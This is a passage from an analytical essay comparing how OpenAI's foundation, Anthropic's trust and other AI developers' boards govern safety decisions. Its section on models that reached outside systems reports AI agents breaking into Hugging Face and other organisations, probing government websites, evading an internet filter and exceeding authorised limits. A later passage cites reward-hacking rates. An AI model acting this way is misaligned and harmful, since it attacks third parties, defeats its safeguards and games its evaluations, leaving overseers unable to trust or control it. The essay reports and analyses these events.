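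On safety, the overlap causes no conflict of legal duties, because both boards must put the mission first. It matters more when the Foundation decides whether to approve a merger, whether OpenAI Group is giving it the staff and technology it needs, and whether to remove any of the company's directors. In those decisions, the nine people who sit on both boards would be judging their own work. The agreement requires them to take an annual course on their two sets of duties.

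The critics also list directors' interests in businesses that deal with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement, they write, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares. Altman had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Shares in a supplier don't show that a contract was a bad deal. But a director who owns part of a chip company can have a financial interest in a model's release even without shares in OpenAI, because the chip company gains when OpenAI orders more chips, and a halted model may need fewer of them.

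### Whether the guardians now do too little

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The directors' firing of Altman is a counterexample if they did it for the sake of the mission. But they failed to keep him out, and their successors had no comparable clash with the company in the two years before Weissman spoke.

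Until the restructuring, OpenAI's stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence "that is safe and benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI Report Card* also objects that the mission no longer includes the word "safe". The attorneys general put in place a stronger protection than that word, a rule that directors must consider only the mission when deciding about safety, but it is odd that the mission itself leaves safety out.

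Not For Private Gain has questioned how much a few part-time directors on the safety committee can do. A committee that never halts a release might be neglecting its job, or it might have persuaded managers to fix the problems beforehand. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing its work. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which could usefully list the models the committee had delayed or changed.

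Fried and Reiter agree with these critics about the near future. They doubt the current directors will do anything as drastic as their predecessors did. OpenAI presumably chose the new ones because it expected them to behave differently. Rivals have caught up, so holding back a model would protect the public less than it might have in 2023, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. They think the directors may well be tempted to put growth first for now.

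The directors who joined Ben & Jerry's new board in 2000 had served quietly before the sale, and nobody foresaw what their successors would do two decades later. OpenAI's directors will also change, and Fried and Reiter expect the risk of another crisis to grow over time.

This warning is reasonable, but it is based on two companies, one of which went 20 years without a public breakdown. Ben & Jerry's directors also had less to fear than OpenAI's would, because people could still buy ice cream if the directors lost their fight. A Foundation director who started a similar fight would remember that the last board to try it lost control within five days.

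Outsiders still have the power that defeated that board, though Microsoft's part of it has changed. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power in the October 2025 deal, according to Fortune (2025), so it would find it harder to cut off that supply. It kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until artificial general intelligence is verified, whichever comes first, so researchers who moved to Microsoft could carry on with much of their work. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a Foundation that wanted to slow the company down would have to consider how to pay for them.

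### OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026, so the number of shares and their price were not public that month. It was last valued at $852 billion, after raising $122 billion in March. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported that the company had not settled the timing. OpenAI said the listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. The company also urgently needs money and reportedly expects to use up more than $100 billion by 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026).

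If OpenAI lists with its present structure, the public will be able to buy its shares while a nonprofit appoints its entire board. Investors already accept similar arrangements elsewhere. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker. Fried and Reiter argue that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors. The Hershey Trust uses the company's profits to run a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation uses them to pay for medical research, so both want high profits, as other shareholders do. But OpenAI's mission may require it to give up profitable projects.

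The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the OpenAI Foundation also has charitable work to pay for. When it held 26% of the company, a delay that cost OpenAI $2 billion would have cost the Foundation about $520 million. The safety committee is not allowed to consider shareholders' profits, but a director could tell herself that $520 million spent on medical research would benefit humanity too.

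## Guardians who can be overruled: Anthropic's trust and founders' share

When the OpenAI Foundation holds back a model, the shares it owns may lose value. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares, so excessive caution costs them no money. The lawyers who designed the trust gave the company's stockholders a way to overrule the trustees. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, that power seems to have moved from investors to the founders and staff.

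### The trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", and the company spent the next two years reworking the idea with outside lawyers. When it announced the resulting trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that AI might bring unusually large harms and benefits to third parties, and that becoming a public benefit corporation allowed its directors to consider those parties but gave them no strong reason to do so.

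The trust was meant to supply the reason by acting as "a different kind of stockholder". Its special Class T shares let it elect one of five directors at first and were to give it a majority within four years. It also gets advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares.

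Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, and Kanika Bahl ran global health and development charities. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Zach Robinson was interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Only Paul Christiano ran an organisation devoted to AI safety. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

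Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", a form Delaware allows, according to an article by the lawyers who drafted it in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Most trusts exist for particular people, such as a child who will inherit money, and those people can sue if the trustees waste the money. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, and the goal of Anthropic's is to see that the company strikes the balance its charter requires.

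The trustees therefore have to balance competing interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when they decide about safety. An Anthropic trustee who supported a director's vote for a risky release could say that she had struck a reasonable balance, and someone who disagreed would also need the right to sue her. The trust agreement gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers mention no similar right for the public, so a trust set up largely to protect people outside the company depends on the company and its stockholders to enforce it.

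Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or help they reasonably need. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would clearly be out of proportion to the benefit. The right to ask should be enough to get a safety report that the trustees know about, but it helps less with one they have never heard of.

The designers also provided three ways to change the trust's powers:

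- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been making agreements with directors they had chosen themselves.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers called the third route a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. Anthropic justified it by saying that the trust was an experiment, and that people rarely get something like this right at the first attempt. The required supermajority would grow along with the trust's power, because the company would have learned more by then and the stakes would be higher. The announcement gave no figures for the supermajority.

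### Five classes of share

According to Anthropic (2026), it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its November offering on Nasdaq. It sold another $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the two sales together raised nearly $120 billion. The sales valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

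The public could buy only one of the five classes of stock that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners, a charitable fund | None on general matters | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
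| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class N shares keep Anthropic's suppliers from voting in its elections. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's account, and neither can vote on general matters. Microsoft likewise had no vote on Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023. The charitable Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds another 6.5% of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). If a holder sells Class N shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes. Suppliers still have contractual rights, covering matters such as when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent.

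The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the trust and did not include the founders' Class F share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on successive drafts. Anthropic later arranged to issue the share just before the offering, so that the company would already be a "controlled company" when trading began and could claim Nasdaq's exemptions. The exemption from having a majority of independent directors may make little difference, because the four directors whom the trust elects are a majority anyway if they count as independent.

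Before the listing, the outside investors who held Anthropic's preferred shares elected one director. That seat is now one of the founders' three.

The founders have a much smaller share of the profits than of the votes. At the end of September 2026, each of the seven had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, counting certain stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they had about 1.7 billion shares, or about 9% of the company, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price. A delay that cost Anthropic $2 billion would cost the founders about $180 million in total. They therefore have more reason than the trustees to avoid delays, but much less than a sole owner would have.

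### Who can overrule the trust now

In 2023, a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trust. By October 2026, loops could find no such rule in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out the rights of each class of shares. The certificate allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only if the trust consented. loops concluded that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

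The blogger thezvi concludes instead, after a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E shares. Employees receive these almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, and the Class E shares expire when the founders' share does.

thezvi's account is one commentator's reading of a long legal document, but it is the only one of the three that describes the terms on which Anthropic listed. It is also hard to see how outside investors could still end the trust by themselves. Suppose that the old override had survived, that it needed two-thirds of the general vote, and that the founders' share counted. Every Class A holder voting together would reach only 49.9%. The founders could reach two-thirds with the support of a third of the Class A votes.

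The listing therefore protects the trust from outside investors but exposes it to the founders. Under the 2023 design, a hostile bidder or an alliance of impatient funds could have tried to buy enough stock to abolish the trust. Now they would also have to persuade the founders, who no longer need investors to abolish it if thezvi is right.

### If the trust wants a pause

Suppose the trustees see worrying test results and want Anthropic to stop work on a model for six months, but all seven founders disagree. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it has to go through the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

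1. The trustees ask the four directors they elected to vote for a pause.
2. If any of the four refuse, the trustees remove them and elect others.
3. The four outvote the other three directors and tell the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop work on the model.
4. If he won't, the directors can dismiss him.
5. The founders ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

The third step is less secure than it looks. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If that seat stays empty, the board could split three to three. Under the pre-listing certificate, the chief executive usually broke ties, so Amodei could have cast the deciding vote on whether to pause his own project.

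Anthropic could still afford a delay of some months. According to Zinner, it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and has about $70.7 billion due under its contracts in the 12 months after September 2026.

The employees would then have the deciding votes. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff forced the directors to back down by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's staff could instead vote with the founders, without needing another employer to go to, and the company would carry on.

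The employees with the most Class E votes may be more sympathetic to the trust than OpenAI's staff were to their board. An employee who has promised most of her shares to charity gains little when a release raises the share price. But her charity does gain, and she may think its work is worth more than the safety gained by a pause. She also probably knows the founders personally, and she may never have met a trustee.

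The share of employees' votes that the founders need therefore matters a great deal. If they need half, the trustees must win over most of the voting staff to keep a pause in place. If the founders need 80%, the trustees need just over a fifth.

Such a dispute may never arise. In a letter published with the prospectus, the founders said Anthropic would keep the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if it lost ground to competitors. They cited a model they had at first held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. But thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and takes the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A dispute is most likely when a rival is close behind, because the founders would then see a pause as giving up the lead for nothing.

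### If shareholders want faster releases

Suppose the founders and trustees agree to delay a model, the share price falls by 20%, and every outside investor wants the model released. The investors can't fill a board seat without the founders' agreement, and even if they had chosen all three of the other directors, the trust's four could outvote them.

Investors have one way to influence the Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and if no majority agrees, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a board candidate. If 70% of Class A votes favour the candidate, 70% of the Class F votes do too, and the candidate wins. The public shareholders would in effect break the founders' tie, although the founders also vote their own Class A shares.

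Otherwise, a large enough shareholder can sue. Smaller shareholders can sell, but that has little effect on a company that has just raised $117 billion.

The investors' best hope is that the founders come to agree with them. A 20% fall from the offer price would cost each founder about $4 billion on paper, while a trustee would lose nothing. The founders' stakes are large enough for them to share other shareholders' concerns, and they have the votes to act on them.

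### If most of the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date, according to Legal 500. According to the founders' letter, its votes pass to the ordinary shareholders once fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Vonk says this could take five years or thirty.

Until then, every departure concentrates power among the founders who stay. With seven founders, it takes four to decide how to cast the 50.1%, with five it takes three, and with three it takes two. Those two could be Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Based on their shareholdings at the time of the listing, they would control a majority of the general vote while owning less than 3% of the company.

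When the founders' share lapses, Class A holders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time, so the founders and staff will lose their means of overruling the trustees. Unless another way to overrule them survives, the trustees would choose their own successors and nobody could vote them out, much like the directors of Ben & Jerry's before 2025.

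The prospectus also has rules for the period after the founders, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic will then have a staggered board, with only some of the directors standing for election each year. A bidder who bought most of the shares would need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors whom shareholders elect. The rules also cover the possibility that the Class T stock ceases to exist, so the trust is not guaranteed to outlast the founders.

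In 2023, the trust's designers wanted it to become harder to overrule as the company gained experience with it. The present terms may do this, but the timing depends on when founders resign or die. The trust would lose its main check after very little experience if five founders left next year, whereas if three stayed for 30 years, the founders could still overrule it long after it had been shown to work.

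### When an override does more harm than good

Both failures that Fried and Reiter describe, at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, happened where investors had no override, and they make a good case for one. Unilever could have used an override to stop the Israeli dispute before half a dozen states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. OpenAI's investors could have reversed Altman's dismissal with a vote, without 700 people threatening to resign. That would probably have led to the same outcome with less danger to the company.

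But an override would also have let Unilever close the factory in Vermont in 2008 over the directors' objections. Unilever was the only shareholder, so it could have met any majority requirement.

An override can be used against trustees whether they are making a mistake or doing their job, so whether it helps depends on the people who use it. Trustees would be right to block the release described earlier, which would earn its developer $20 billion but, because of a 1% chance of disaster, leave everyone taken together $80 billion worse off on average. But if they mistakenly blocked a harmless model that would also earn $20 billion and be worth another $30 billion to its users, they would cost everyone taken together $50 billion.

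Shareholders, including founders who own 9% of the company, can expect to gain from both releases. Founders who cared only about their money would want to overrule the trust both times. If they always succeeded and the trustees were right half the time, then for every two decisions the override would prevent a $50 billion mistake and cause an expected loss of $80 billion. With these figures, the override does more good than harm only if the trustees are right less than about 38% of the time.

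The founders may well care about more than money, since they set up the trust. Owners with even a modest concern for strangers would turn down the dangerous release, and such founders would not overrule trustees who were right. But the public would then be relying on the founders' good judgement, and the trust exists for cases where that judgement fails.

Giving employees a say in overrides can improve decisions if they understand the evidence. If they join the founders in three-quarters of the cases where the trustees are mistaken but in only a quarter of those where the trustees are right, the override is worth having unless the trustees are right more than about 65% of the time. Researchers who have seen the test results might judge this well, but sales staff who have heard only the founders' side probably wouldn't.

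These calculations leave out how the override affects trustees who expect to lose. A trustee has little reason to take a step as drastic as removing directors if she thinks the founders will reverse it within weeks. She might instead choose directors the founders like, to keep some influence. The founders would then get their way without using the override, and outsiders would see no sign of a conflict.

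A waiting period could preserve more of the trust's power. If the founders and staff could overrule the trustees only after six months, a six-month pause would last its full term, and engineers could use the time to fix the model or show that it was safe. Investors would know that a foolish decision could last six months at most. The delay would do less good if the company's rivals were only weeks behind, and half a year of confusion over who was in charge could drive staff away. A company could limit that damage by applying the waiting period only to decisions about particular models and letting a vote on the dismissal of a chief executive take effect sooner.

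### Is the trust powerless?

Critics of Anthropic's trust can point out that it can't give orders, that the directors it elects may never vote on the decisions that matter, and that the founders may be able to overrule it with the help of people who work for them. Vonk argues that Anthropic has deliberately removed shareholder oversight, which leaves governments as the remaining check on seven founders and five trustees.

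The secrecy of the terms makes the criticism harder to answer. Before the listing, loops pointed out that the trust was also party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in certain ways. He called on Anthropic to release both documents, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable models. Investors can refuse to buy shares on terms they can't see, but the public, whom the trust is supposed to serve, has no such choice.

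The designers would reply that the critics are looking for the wrong kind of power. Anthropic expected the trust to matter in extreme events, not in everyday business, where it thinks safety and commercial success usually go together. It expected the trust to work mainly by changing directors' incentives beforehand. A director who knows that the trustees can replace her has a reason to ask whether the company has tested a model for catastrophic risks, even if they never speak to her. Lawyers who had been Anthropic's outside counsel on the project wrote the defence in the Harvard forum, so they had an interest in presenting the trust well. But the mechanism they describe is real, and boards elected by shareholders work in the same way.

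"Powerless" is too strong a word for the trustees. Musk and Zuckerberg can choose most or all of their companies' directors without asking anyone. Anthropic's founders can't, and if thezvi is right, they would have to win a vote among their own staff to remove the trustees. Such a vote would be hard to keep secret at a company with about 5,300 employees, and the founders would have to explain to customers, regulators and new recruits why they had overruled the people they had appointed to protect humanity. These are real drawbacks, though perhaps small ones compared with falling behind in a race.

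The trustees' choices so far suggest they see their job as finding capable directors. In October 2026 their appointees were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis. None of them made his career in AI safety. thezvi says the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Experienced executives may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, and Narasimhan runs a company that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. But these directors would depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them how dangerous a model was.

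The trustees have also been slow to fill vacancies. They have had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. One of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left the trust with three directors on a board of six, where Amodei could usually break a tie. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, one of the five trustee positions was also vacant.

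## Whether the form of control shows in conduct

If mission guardians matter, the companies that have them should act differently from the others when safety is expensive. A delayed release would be good evidence of this if it cost the company a lot of money, if the guardian or the directors it chose had insisted on it, and if a rival under owner control had released an equally dangerous model. Without that comparison, the delay might be what any company would have done. Without knowing who insisted, we might credit the guardian with a decision that managers made.

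This approach will miss overseers whose influence isn't public. Anthropic expects its trust to matter mainly by making directors more careful beforehand. If managers tested a model for an extra month because they expected awkward questions from those directors, outsiders would see the longer test but not the reason for it.

### Models that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models online. AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) that nearly 700 of them took part. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

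In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to an agent that got round an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The lost sales were probably limited, since *AI #195*, on Zvi's blog thezvi, listed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the new models of mid-November.

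Anthropic had similar trouble. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

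Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google restricted early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

| Company, and who controls its board | Models that reached outside systems | Pauses, delays and restricted releases in 2026 | Who decided, where known |
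|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a nonprofit foundation | Hugging Face break-in; government websites; outside chatbot | Training pauses in August and September; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Announced by the company; the Foundation's part is unclear |
| Anthropic: a trust, with the founders choosing a minority | Break-ins at three organisations, then a fourth incident | Mythos restricted in April; some training paused in August; next model's training delayed in November | Amodei announced the November delay; the trustees' part is unclear |
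| Google: Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its founders | None widely reported | Argon restricted at first | Announced by the company |
| Meta: Zuckerberg | None widely reported | Muse delayed | Announced by Zuckerberg |
| xAI: Musk, through SpaceX | None widely reported | None widely reported | Not applicable |

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed attacks on real organisations. A company run purely for its shareholders would also have reason to stop and fix the problem, if only to avoid lawsuits, so these pauses are little evidence of how guardians affect a company's conduct.

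The gaps in the table are harder to interpret. xAI may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked for them or reported them. Guardians might make a company more willing to publish bad news, but OpenAI had little choice in July, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in several days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it.

Meta's delay also shows that a company doesn't need a guardian to hold back a model. Zuckerberg has most of the votes, so he can accept a loss without asking other shareholders. He had a reason to publicise the delay, though, as he was suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown when he mentioned it.

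### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

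A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may protect nobody. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises an essay in which Amodei himself says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A promise that applies only when Anthropic has a significant lead may therefore seldom apply.

The trust gained the right to elect most of Anthropic's board in the same month. It is not clear whether the trustees preferred the weaker pledge or opposed the change but failed to reverse it by July, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that Anthropic restore the earlier pledge.

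The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Two of the four companies that retreated have guardians. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios's report on the findings, described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative.

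### Decisions that cost Anthropic money

Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few trusted organisations in early April because the model was so good at finding security flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws and could in some cases write a working attack for under $50. Giving up general sales of its most powerful model probably cost the company a lot of money.

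The trustees may have pressed for this restriction, but the public evidence doesn't show that they did. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* credits the company and doesn't mention the trustees. The trust would have to work through directors such as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. These two trust appointees made up the board's safety and risk committee in October, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Minutes showing that directors had overruled managers who wanted to sell Mythos widely would be far better evidence than the restriction.

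The American government's involvement later in the year makes the two guardian-led companies harder to compare with the others, because a company obeying the government would have restricted its model whoever elected its board. On 12 June the government blocked Anthropic from offering Mythos to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

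Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, objecting to autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract. That immediate loss makes the refusal better evidence than a promise. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the trustees had asked for the refusal and that a rival had accepted the same terms. Anthropic's restraint also had limits. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link to an air strike on a school. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the model in that case.

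The November delay comes closest to a case that would show a difference. On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

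Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2. Zvi read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic's self-imposed delay is some evidence against that reading.

But OpenAI has a guardian too, and it didn't announce a similar delay. Google is also only a partial comparison, because nobody outside the companies knows whether its next model needed the same precautions. And Anthropic's chief executive, who is also one of its founders, announced its delay. The trustees may have encouraged him, or he may have wanted the delay anyway.

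Anthropic was also less strict with itself than Amodei wants the law to be. It planned to test a 14-day wait before using a new leading model in research on future models, while he proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The difference is understandable because a law would also bind rivals, but it suggests that competition still limits how much caution Anthropic will accept on its own.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

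### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine a company's safety work with access similar to an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. By early December, OpenAI had announced that it was allowing "at least some form" of them, as Zvi put it in *AI #197*.

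The clearest difference between the companies with guardians and the others is that OpenAI and Anthropic made the pledge first. The pledge isn't very expensive, however, and each company's chief executive announced it himself. A company may also gain from evaluators if they reassure customers and officials. The difference may not last, because *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given all leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

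Embedded evaluators are useful only if they can see what matters and publish what they find. METR (2026), which tests AI models, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't run the tests it needed to check the final safeguards on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains. Employee-like access could solve the Security Institute's problem, but METR's would remain if the company kept the right to approve what evaluators publish.

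### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of a company's conduct than a list of pauses can. The latest edition, Summer 2026, includes nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

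The table gives the results for five of the nine. The last column averages the five letter grades other than governance and accountability, using the index's point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

| Developer | Overall | Governance and accountability | Preparing for extreme risks | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | 2.1 |
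| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | D | 2.0 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | 1.0 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | 0.5 |

Governance needs separate treatment because one of its four indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Counting that indicator as evidence that guardians improve conduct would be circular. Leaving out the whole governance area doesn't change the order of the five companies, but it almost eliminates OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind.

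The two companies with guardians have the highest scores. But Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns outright, is 0.65 points behind Anthropic and 1.36 points ahead of xAI. The differences among owner-controlled companies are therefore larger than the gap between the best of them and Anthropic. A guardian can't be the reason Google DeepMind is so much more careful than xAI, because neither company has one.

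The index also has little bearing on the hardest decisions. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and most of the pauses. The institute acknowledges it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Reviewers can also give more credit to companies that publish more, and xAI didn't answer the survey. The reviewers thought no company was adequately prepared for extreme risks.

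Tests of the models themselves give a more mixed picture. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing in December. Among other things, it measures reward hacking, when a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what they read, with Anthropic's close behind.

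These scores may reflect engineering skill more than anyone's willingness to give up profit, and Gemini 3.8 Flash isn't Google's most advanced model. Gray Swan says it controls its findings and funds its public evaluations independently, but its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs the safety committee at the OpenAI Foundation.

### What five companies can show

Even if guardians made a large difference, we might not see it in the records of only five companies. Suppose a guardian doubles the chance that a company holds back a dangerous model, from 30% to 60%, and each company faces one such decision. There would be only about a 12% chance that the two companies with guardians, OpenAI and Anthropic, both held back and the other three all released. If guardians had no effect and every company held back 30% of the time, that chance would be about 3%. We should therefore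 expect a mixed record like that of 2026 whether or not guardians make a difference.

The five decisions wouldn't be independent either. The companies watch one another's releases, face the same officials and compete for the same researchers. Musk and Altman both welcomed Amodei's call to slow down, although they run companies with very different boards. Most of what the public knows about the decisions comes from the companies, which choose what to disclose and how to explain it. When a company announces that it delayed a model for safety, outsiders can rarely check whether the model was ready.

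The hardest problem is that the same people often chose both a company's structure and its policies. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times. People who worried enough about AI to set up a trust might have restricted Mythos without one, so their caution could explain both decisions.

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, distrusts arrangements that depend on those executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. He doesn't think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

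We would need to see a guardian and a founder disagree to separate their influence. The only public case at these five companies was at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and agreed to his return within five days. Anthropic's trustees have had no comparable public dispute with its founders.

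## Laws that say whom directors serve, and who can enforce them

OpenAI and Anthropic have guardians because their founders wanted them, but legislatures can tell directors whom to serve. Some have only let directors consider outsiders' interests, while others have put a public official in charge of protecting those interests.

The pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudster using an AI model owns no shares in the developer, doesn't work there and never signed a contract with it. Under almost all of these laws she can do nothing herself, so she needs somebody else who has the power to act and a reason to use it.

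### Permission to consider others

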